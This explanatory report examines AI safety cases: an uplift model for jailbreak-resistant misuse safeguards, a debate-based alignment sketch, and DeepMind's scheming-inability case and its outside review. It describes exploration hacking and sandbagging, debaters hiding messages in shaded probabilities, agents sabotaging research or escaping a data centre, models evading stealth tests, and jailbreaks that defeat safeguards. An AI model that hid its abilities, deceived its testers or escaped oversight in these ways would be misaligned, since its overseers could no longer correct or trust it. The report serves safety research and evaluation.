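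The numbers in this example are invented. There are ten attempts a year. Setting D to 1 counts successful attacks instead of damage. Getting past the safeguards takes twice as long as the work itself, so an attempt takes three times as long as it would with an unguarded assistant.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with safeguards |
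|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 9 months | 10% | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| Weighted average | | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

With safeguards, a three-month attempt contains one month of useful work, so its chance of success is 3%, the same as for a one-month attempt with an unguarded assistant. A one-month attempt with safeguards contains ten days of useful work, so its chance is zero, because Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work.

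At these averages, ten attempts a year would produce 0.10 successful attacks without the assistant, 0.50 with an assistant that has no safeguards and 0.15 with one that has them. The assistant with safeguards adds 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every twenty years on average, compared with 0.40 a year for the assistant without them. The safeguards remove seven-eighths of the added risk, largely by stopping the attackers who give up after a month.

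With a result of 0.05, the developer could release the assistant if the threshold were 0.10 but not if it were 0.02. Most safety frameworks describe levels of risk in words, so Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues would have the developer first convert them into numbers. They aim for a dangerous model with safeguards to pose no more risk than a less capable model without them. Neither the uplift model nor the cyber template helps the developer choose the threshold.

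### Three policies and the claim tree

A test before release cannot settle the matter, because a much larger group of users will then start looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore follows three policies:

- Before release, it tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- After release, the red team keeps working. Its members can spend months on the search and use whatever an attacker could find or buy.
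- If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer fixes the problem within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

The complete argument has the following main claims, where T is the threshold:

- **C0:** The assistant does not raise a given class of risks by more than T.
  - **C1:** It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
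  - **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below T.
    - **C2.1:** The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    - **C2.2:** The evaluations do not underestimate the risk one month ahead.
    - **C2.3:** The estimated risk one month ahead is below T.
  - **C3:** The safeguards stay in place and remain effective.

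Most of the detail is under C2.2, where the developer has to show that the requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones, that the red team is good enough and that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. It also has to show that it has not overestimated the time attackers lose to bans, and that the uplift model errs on the side of overestimating risk.

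C2.1 has two versions. In the paper's summary, the month begins when the developer sees the risk rising towards the threshold. In the full claim tree, it begins when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, so the risk could be too high for up to a month. Only the first version fits the third policy and the forecast in C2.3, so a developer should use that one.

### Whether the requests and the red team are good enough

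If the experts leave out an easier route to harm, the safeguards can pass the test while that route stays open. In the claim tree, the experts' own assessment is the only evidence that the requests are representative. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write a representative set for risks with many routes. They suggest choosing requests that are especially easy to get fulfilled, or especially close to legitimate uses. If the red team cannot get these fulfilled, it probably cannot get the others fulfilled.

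An argument that relies on misuse safeguards needs evidence for each type of misuse, because safeguards can protect against some types better than others. AISI found that experts could need much more time to break the same model's safeguards for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Even within one category, a model sometimes answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Cybersecurity misuse is difficult to safeguard against because a defender looking for flaws in a program asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

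The safety case includes the claim that red team members are better, on average, than individual novices. Averages may be the wrong comparison, because once one talented user publishes a jailbreak, every novice can use it. The developer therefore also has to worry about the best person among millions of users. The proposed solution is to keep testing after release and let the red team use anything that others publish. This makes the safety case depend less on finding every weakness first and more on noticing quickly when someone else has found one. A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret could go unnoticed, although it would also help fewer people.

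The uplift model also shows why the time to a first jailbreak is an incomplete measure. The expert in AISI's test took seven hours. If a novice needed ten times as long, that would be 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, in an attempt that may last for months. If the jailbreak then worked for every request, finding it would slow the attacker only slightly. To triple the length of an attempt, as in the invented example, the developer would have to make the attacker start again repeatedly, through bans and daily retraining.

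Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues include these safeguards for that reason, and adapt the test to them. In real use, a novice might benefit from a new jailbreak for only a few requests before the next day's retraining, but a red-team member could use it to work through the whole list at once. During the test, the developer retrains after every third fulfilled request, because its experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. If novices could use more, the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

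### Whether a month is fast enough

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues arbitrarily chose one month as the time limit for a developer to restrict access, then checked it with a simulation. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a certain day a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. From then on, they progress as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so restricting access within one month would be soon enough.

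The result depends on attacks being slow. In the simulation, most attackers are still far from success when the safeguards fail. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues say a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such threats as an open question. They also find this kind of safety case difficult to justify when a few requests are enough to do significant harm.

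Hacking now appears to be one of these cases. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy. At that rate, an attacker could carry out more than 40 attacks in a row in a 30-day month, and many more with several copies of the model. Real networks differ from Zero Energy, but even an attack that took ten times as long would finish within a week. The inability argument has most clearly failed in cybersecurity, but a developer could not simply apply the biology example there. The developer would need to detect and stop misuse within hours, or show that the victims could withstand it.

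Even for slow threats, the evidence that the developer will act in time is its own written policies. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, but a drill would not resolve Barrett and colleagues' doubt about whether a company would act as promptly in a real case.

### Guesses in the uplift model

The developer can measure how long a red team takes, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the patience of attackers, the damage and the chance of success. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so there is little data to check these estimates against. In the invented example, 30 attempts a year instead of 10 would raise the added risk from 0.05 to 0.15. With a threshold of 0.10, this alone would change the decision, even if the red team had done its work well.

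Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, and that a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values. They also recognise that pessimism at every step could produce constant false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. They consider reliable evaluations that do not depend on very cautious assumptions an important subject for further research.

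Even with pessimistic inputs, the model could underestimate risk because it assumes the same number of attempts whether or not the assistant is available. A capable assistant might lead more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts in the example to 20, there would be 0.30 successful attacks a year with the guarded assistant, compared with 0.10 without it. The added risk would be 0.20 attacks a year, four times the original estimate, with no change in the safeguards.

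The comparison with a world without the assistant also becomes harder to interpret as other models improve. If a rival's open-weight model raised the existing risk from 0.10 to 0.15, the guarded assistant in the example might seem to add nothing. That could fairly describe one company's contribution, but if every developer counts the others' models as part of the existing risk, each can report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing.

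### Inability inside the safeguards argument

UK AISI predicted in 2024 that an argument based on safeguards would still rely partly on inability, and this example does. Under C1, the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one route. The developer therefore has to show, from capability tests, that the assistant could not do so by helping experts, helping novices in some other way or acting on its own. The developer could not make that claim about cyberattacks for a model that can break into a hardened network without help, and would need a separate argument for each kind of attacker and for the model's own actions.

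The evidence for C3 is also incomplete. It consists of the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Anyone who stole a copy of the model could run it without the safeguards, as with an open-weight model. The more useful a model is for espionage or sabotage, the more reason a government has to steal it, so a developer would need to add evidence about its computer security.

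Finally, the developer has to show that the model behaves in the safeguard tests as it does with real users. A model that pretended to be well protected during testing would make every measurement of effort worthless. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues considered this implausible in 2025 because they thought that a model was unlikely to have goals that led it to help novices cause mass harm, and that current models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. AISI had likewise found models that underperformed in tests when told to, but none that had done so unprompted. Both of the reasons Clymer and colleagues gave depend on the models of the time, and the second is itself an inability argument. Once a model can deceive its testers, the developer needs evidence about its goals.

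## An argument that a model is aligned: the debate sketch of May 2025

In May 2025 the institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), its first attempt at an argument that rests on a model's honesty. The paper sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system capable of severe harm will not cause it on its own initiative. Researchers at the institute and Redwood Research had published a sketch of a control argument in January. The debate sketch was the first detailed sketch of the type of argument that Clymer and colleagues call trustworthiness, and the first whose main evidence was theory about training rather than test results.

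### An agent whose work people cannot check

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, which works only if people can recognise good answers. If a model writes a research paper that would take an expert two weeks to reproduce, a reviewer with one afternoon may reward a persuasive mistake, and the model learns to be persuasive. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of giving accurate feedback on such work.

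The system in the sketch is slightly more capable than people and does AI research inside an AI company. It could sabotage that research by faking data, running misleading experiments or leaving bugs in code. One copy, the "oracle", discusses research plans with staff but cannot run code. The other is an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a technical question about AI research and let it work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper that would have taken a person one to two weeks. Staff then reset the data centre.

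Buhl, Pfau and colleagues work out the argument only for the agent. The oracle would need a similar argument that also covers attempts to manipulate or blackmail staff, and the developer would have to show that the two copies cannot secretly work together.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI debaters argue over an answer, a person judges the result, and training rewards the winner. If the best way to win is to tell the truth, both debaters should learn to be honest.

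A debate usually narrows as it goes on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a long piece of code. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The AI traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a step that uses a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs. The judge can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

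In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could use this method to settle an enormous range of questions before a judge with modest resources. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit those limits. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly establish that it is not prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater does not know which and will probably challenge the wrong one.

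The researcher Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters. Both sides know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it, so the honest side cannot refute the argument.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl, Pfau and colleagues had in mind, makes the honest debater's job easier. The prover, Alice, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

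In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 10% chance of containing it. Whichever range Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, and by one point after another round of splitting. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the factor unless she can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results about the protocol. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can win on average, even if her argument is unstable. That average is over many questions, so a wrong answer can still win some debates.

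The sketch came out before this proof did. The first version of the proof, from June 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors of the paper, found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026. A safety case that cited the first version would have relied on a faulty proof.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) also presented the protocol to other alignment researchers online, in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was more excited about experiments to make debate work in practice than about theory alone.

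### The four claims

The argument for the agent has four main claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could do noticeably better with a different strategy.
- Close to that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
- Further training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
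- An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. The developer therefore has to show that the agent has learned to play a game well and that only correct answers win, rather than identify the agent's goals or define scheming precisely. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case this way. They suggested combining the approach with independent arguments, for example from tests designed to elicit misbehaviour or from studies of the model's internal workings.

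### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Training may not find a good equilibrium, even if one provably exists. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues point out that algorithms can efficiently solve games of this kind when all possible strategies fit in a table, but they call this weak evidence that training will succeed, because a language model's possible arguments do not fit in one. Training might also stop at a worse equilibrium, and they had no good evidence against that.

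The first experiment to train language models with the full prover-estimator protocol used difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the method failed. The experimenters concluded that small scale was not the only reason, since the way language models learn did not satisfy the theory's assumptions. Irving and his co-founders at Resolution wrote in 2026 that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

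A model might also prevent training from working by deliberately not trying certain responses, which is called exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens the responses that earn a reward when the model tries them, so it cannot strengthen a response the model never tries. A debater could keep a counterargument from people by never using it, and its scores would level off as if it had reached its best play. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues guess that exploration hacking is the main way their first claim could fail.

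To rule it out, the developer needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Another is to use the best of many answers from a weaker, trusted model to estimate how much the stronger one should be able to discover. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues did not know how to get a reliable guarantee and called this a major gap. They expected to need new methods for examining the inside of a model.

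In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models kept underperforming during reinforcement learning that should have brought out their ability, while still doing well on related tasks. Some ordinary frontier models also reasoned about holding back, without being trained to, when given enough information about how they were being trained.

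Jang and colleagues also found that monitors could detect their specially trained models, and that fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. But a strategy that researchers taught a model is easier to detect than one the model devised itself. Fine-tuning is also less useful for the agent in the sketch, because someone has to supply examples of good work, and the developer is using debate because people cannot reliably recognise good work at that level.

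### Whether the game rewards correct answers

The developer cannot test the second claim by comparing the agent's answers with the truth, since nobody has the true answers to new research questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues instead imagine an exhaustive debate, in which the debaters explore every possible argument and counterargument and a judge rules on each line of argument. Such a debate would be far too large to run, but the developer argues that it would give mostly correct answers, and that a real debate, which follows only one line, gives nearly the same answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of who is better even though it follows only one path through the possible moves.

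Because the real debate only approximates the exhaustive one, the argument has to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a constant, here called s. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most s × e.

Suppose a conclusion holds if most of five experiments support it, and all five do. At least three would have to be wrong to overturn it, so s is 5/3. If each experiment has a 6% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. A mathematical proof with five necessary steps has an s of 5, so a 6% chance of error in each step allows up to a 30% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

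The number of debates needed for a useful training signal also depends on the constant s, growing roughly as s to the power of the number of levels in the debate. With six levels, that factor is about 21 for the experiments and 15,625 for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts of an argument, leaving debate for less exact evidence. They also assume that each step has only a few subclaims, because their limit on Bob's computation includes the factor 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than 10¹⁸ for twenty.

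If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. This is safe, but it means the agent can't help with that question. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues had no evidence on how many research questions have stable arguments.

Some truths may not suit debate. For example, an experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail without being able to prove it step by step. A false claim can also look valid if Alice uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, because the judge sees only the last subclaim in the chain. Some other protocols use cross-examination to expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

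The judges are another source of error. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but the agent learns to exploit a bias that all the judges share. A developer can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, but the judges may be less reliable on questions without known answers. Irving warned that such biases could make even the exhaustive debate unsafe, regardless of the quality of debate training. He was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

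People cannot judge every debate, so an AI model would judge in their place by imitating them. The developer must then show that this model does not deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps to help the agent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues suggest arguing that the model is incapable of such deception, though they doubt whether this would work for a very capable judge. The alignment argument, like the one for misuse safeguards, therefore relies partly on the claim that someone or something lacks a capability.

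A debater can also pursue a hidden aim while giving only correct answers. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and can be slightly wrong without losing. The debater can therefore send a message by shading each number up or down. Each number carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the opponent check for a persistent bias across several rounds, which made more work for the judge. Their result does not directly apply to prover-estimator debate, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues had noticed that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims may similarly miss one that misleads with true claims.

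### Experiments on debate

When the sketch appeared, the experimental evidence for debate came mostly from easier settings. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues cite studies led by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and Samuel Arnesen, in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Most of the earlier experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. If only the debaters can read the passage, an honest debater can often settle a dispute by quoting it.

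The benefit of debate had not carried over to settings where the judges had the same or nearly the same information as the debaters; the cited evidence includes two studies led by Alicia Parrish in 2022 and one led by Zachary Kenton in 2024. These settings are closer to the one in the sketch, where staff could open every file the agent produced and still not understand what it had done. The experiments also used simple debates with few levels, so they hardly tested whether obfuscated arguments would become common.

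*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) makes another criticism of these experiments, that their designs do not carry over to other oversight methods. It proposes scoring every method by how much better a truthful agent does than a deceptive one. This would help a developer choose between methods, but the developer would still have to show that the chosen method works on tasks too difficult for people to check.

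### Low-stakes settings

Debate training does not guarantee that the agent will stay honest once deployed. The agent will face new kinds of questions, and it may have behaved well in training only to avoid changes to its goals. The developer therefore also holds debates about every answer and action during deployment, and retrains the agent at regular intervals. This limits the harm only if the agent cannot do too much damage between retrainings.

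Buhl, Pfau and colleagues use Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which ρ × k is small compared with the total value at stake. Here ρ is the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions before the next retraining.

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent makes a million decisions a year for a research programme worth £10 million. Its worst possible decision wastes £10 of computing time, and the company retrains it after every 100 decisions. The company can lose at most £1,000 before the next retraining, so the setting is low-stakes. Now suppose one decision could release malicious code and cause £1 billion of damage. Even if the company retrained the agent after every decision, £1 billion would be at risk.

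Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned agent is at most about

ρk√T + ρε′T,

ignoring constant factors. The first term is the cost of the mistakes that the agent makes before retraining corrects them, and the second is the cost of the mistakes that debate never corrects. If the uncorrected error rate ε′ is 1%, the first term is £1 million in the first year, or £1 per decision, and the second is £100,000, or 10p per decision. After 100 million decisions, the first has also fallen to 10p per decision, while the second is unchanged. More retraining cannot reduce the second term, so a long deployment depends increasingly on how accurate debate can make the agent.

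### Whether an offline data centre is low-stakes

A scheming agent would make its mistakes where the judges could not see them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. The developer estimates how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, then argues that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 50 bad actions (again, the numbers are invented). The agent would average 20 bad actions per run. If errors were independent, the chance of 50 or more would be less than one in ten million. But an agent attempting sabotage can choose when to make its errors. Over 100 runs, a 1% error rate allows 2,000 bad actions, so the agent could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take only bad actions in the other. The developer needs a limit on bad actions in each run, but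 the theorem about prover-estimator debate limits only the average.

The developer also holds several debates about the finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false result, the chance of five debates all missing it would be 1 in 100,000. Repeating the debate would help little, however, if the paper exploited a bias that the judges share.

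The agent might also hide malicious code in its output or escape from the data centre. Either could take far fewer bad actions than sabotaging a paper, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues leave the arguments about these risks for later. Escape is a more serious concern now than it was in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra has taken control of Zero Energy, the institute's hardened test network, in under six hours, and the agent in the sketch might have 12. That agent has no outside connection to attack through, but the developer would have to show that the isolation can withstand such a capable attacker.

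The developer also depends on the reset, because otherwise the agent could continue its sabotage from one run to the next. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that successive copies of the model might coordinate without contact because they reason alike.

A single paper can also be high-stakes if the company acts on it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues hoped that an agent in a low-stakes setting could do alignment research to make later, more dangerous systems safe. A false result could then lead the company to release one of those systems. In May 2026 three of the sketch's four authors examined this risk with Aleksandr Bowkis in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if they were not trying to sabotage anything.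 Training a model to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Debate may not catch these mistakes, because it breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain results. Suppose that each of ten papers has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and makes them all wrong, that chance rises to at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues found no existing oversight protocol that handles shared errors satisfactorily. They suggest testing new protocols on problems that only experts can check.

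For settings that are high-stakes from the start, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues offer only early ideas. One is to have the agent propose several actions and debate them before it carries one out. This would lead to fewer errors, but a single error might be enough to cause serious harm.

### The research and funding that followed

A new alignment team made the gaps in the sketch one of its research agendas, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. The team planned to greatly expand research on debate and to use safety case sketches to set research agendas in other areas. Jacob Pfau wrote in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the team would also fund alignment work elsewhere.

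The funding came through the Alignment Project, which the institute launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The project's scope was much wider than debate. The institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

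By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were also among its backers. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In one project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method with a more predictable outcome, which bears on whether training would reach the right equilibrium. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives shape an AI system's behaviour. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

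The AI Security Institute expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026. Applications have remained closed, and *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Irving, who worked on the sketch, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) that the institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived, then split it into several teams because different risks needed different work. For example, researchers could attack safeguards against misuse that companies already used, but when the institute began work on AI control, no developer had measures to test. His own technical advice shifted from mostly safety cases to a much broader range of subjects, with alignment as his main specialism.

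His co-founders at Resolution include Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts of the alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks learn. Other alignment researchers from the institute joined them. They plan to raise $100 million to $150 million initially and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. One of their aims is to prove that methods such as debate lead to safe behaviour if training goes on long enough, under stated assumptions about the training process. They do not expect to prove this for neural networks themselves, so they also plan experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still recruiting for its alignment team, including for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents.

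## A developer's published safety case and its outside reviewers, 2025 to 2026

The institute's template and debate sketch were about hypothetical systems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for a real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Mary Phuong and eight colleagues. Their inability argument is that even if the model had misaligned goals, it would not be good enough at scheming, or pursuing those goals covertly, to cause severe harm.

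### Two abilities that a scheming model would need

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* restates the argument's two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get round oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. The other is at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, such as which tools it can reach. In the second, DeepMind claims that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, which would be enough to prevent such harm if the first claim is right.

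Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names the three threats behind this reasoning: a model working inside the company could sabotage code, sabotage research or steer people towards bad decisions.

DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with human staff. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. If the company watches a model at least as closely as it watches its staff, the model would have to be as stealthy as those few employees to do the same.

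DeepMind's case has much in common with the institute's cyber template. Both are inability arguments structured as a tree of claims, both use proxy tasks and human scores, and both list sandbagging and poor elicitation as defeaters. Both also attach some evidence directly to a claim without an argument for why the evidence supports it. David Lindner worked on both DeepMind's case and the scheming paper that Apollo Research wrote with Tomek Korbak of the institute. DeepMind's case is what that paper calls a scheming inability argument.

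The template and DeepMind's safety case differ mainly in the source of the harm. The template covers a person who uses a model to attack someone, so the developer has to measure how much the model helps. In DeepMind's safety case, the model itself is the attacker, so the developer can test it without a human user.

### How Gemini did on the tests

DeepMind wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In a stealth test, the model must achieve a devious objective without arousing suspicion. For example, it might work in customer support, where it could resolve more requests by breaking the company's rules. In many of the situational awareness tests, the model cannot finish its task until it notices that one of its own settings, such as a limit on the length of its answers, is blocking it.

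The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the results for a preview version from March 2025. The model had 50 attempts at each test and ran with software that prompted it to reason, reflect and plan.

| Ability | Tests | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 11 | No success on eight; 42% on its best test, where it had to give itself access to more tools |
| Stealth | 5 | Low success on three; about 44% and 35% on the other two, similar to human performance |

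Google concluded that the model was not good enough at either ability to reach its threshold for concern. However, 50 failures in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, by the Wilson interval. A company may run a model thousands of times in its daily work, so a 7% success rate would mean many successes. A model that schemed unreliably would probably also fail often enough for someone to catch it, but safety would then depend on people watching the model as well as on its inability.

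Google repeated the tests on later models and reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Outside testers had found that this model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied with the inability argument, saying that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

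Yet Google had not tied these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk, because it considered the approach too new, so the public could not tell what score would have stopped a release. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on its misalignment tests for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gave no details. Google said the model was too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

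### Six reviewers and four person-months

In April 2026 a six-person team led by Stephen Barrett published its review of DeepMind's safety case. The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, and one of the method's two creators, Robin Bloomfield, was a member. Each member worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents.

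The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and thought the argument more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. They then judged it by the standard they would apply to a real deployment decision, which was demanding because they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, but Google's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed fourteen purposes DeepMind might have had for the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

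The safety case left several basic terms undefined. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers thought a developer still has to tell readers what its claim covers. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They took these figures from New York's RAISE Act, a state AI law, and the risk scale of a British security agency.

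The case also covered only "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind or by the whole of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees, and billions of people use Android and Chrome. A mistake in the next Android update poses a very different risk from one in a research team's experiment, so a reviewer needs to know which teams will use the model and what it can change.

The wording of the top-level claim caused another problem. DeepMind's text is mostly about harm through scheming, but the claim in its diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. With that wording, DeepMind has to rule out severe harm from accidents as well as from scheming, and the stealth tests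 provide little evidence about accidents.

### The comparison with human employees

The reviewers looked for evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram refers to "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph, which they called an intuitive analogy. They offered two counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one accepted change to an important system was enough to cause the damage, without exceptional stealth.

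Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage meets it. The outage therefore contradicts the diagram's claim, as written, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Because the outage was an accident, DeepMind could answer that its case is about deliberate sabotage. But a model could also make the same kind of change on purpose and leave people to assume that it was a mistake.

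The reviewers also doubted that a company would watch its models as closely as it watches its staff. A model works faster than a person and can produce more code than anyone can read. Copies of a model share the same faults, and the people checking its work tend to relax as they come to trust it. DeepMind had listed several of these doubts itself but still expected its case to hold for the near future. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the doubts left DeepMind's claim unsupported.

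A model might also need less stealth or situational awareness than DeepMind assumed. An engineer could give it the passwords and network details that it would otherwise have to discover. The reviewers describe an engineer who lets a coding assistant change live systems. The change passes the automatic checks and a colleague approves it, but the new settings later cause a failure across Google Cloud that stops payments and flights. The reviewers considered this scenario moderately plausible, and it requires neither ability.

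In another of their scenarios, a misaligned model weakens the safeguards for its successor. The first model might slightly loosen a scoring rule while helping to write the company's safety tests. Months later, a more dangerous model passes those tests. A safety case that covers one model at a time could miss this, because the first model causes no severe harm itself.

These doubts matter because of the "either/or" in DeepMind's second branch. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. If severe harm needs both abilities, the chance that the model is missing at least one is

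1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96.

If either ability alone could lead to severe harm, the model has to lack both, and the chance of that is

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The same test results therefore give 96% or 64% confidence, depending on a premise that DeepMind supported mainly with an analogy and references to other papers. The reviewers advised DeepMind to argue that the model lacks both abilities. That argument would be safer, but Gemini's results on two of the stealth tests would make it harder to support.

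### What the tests can support

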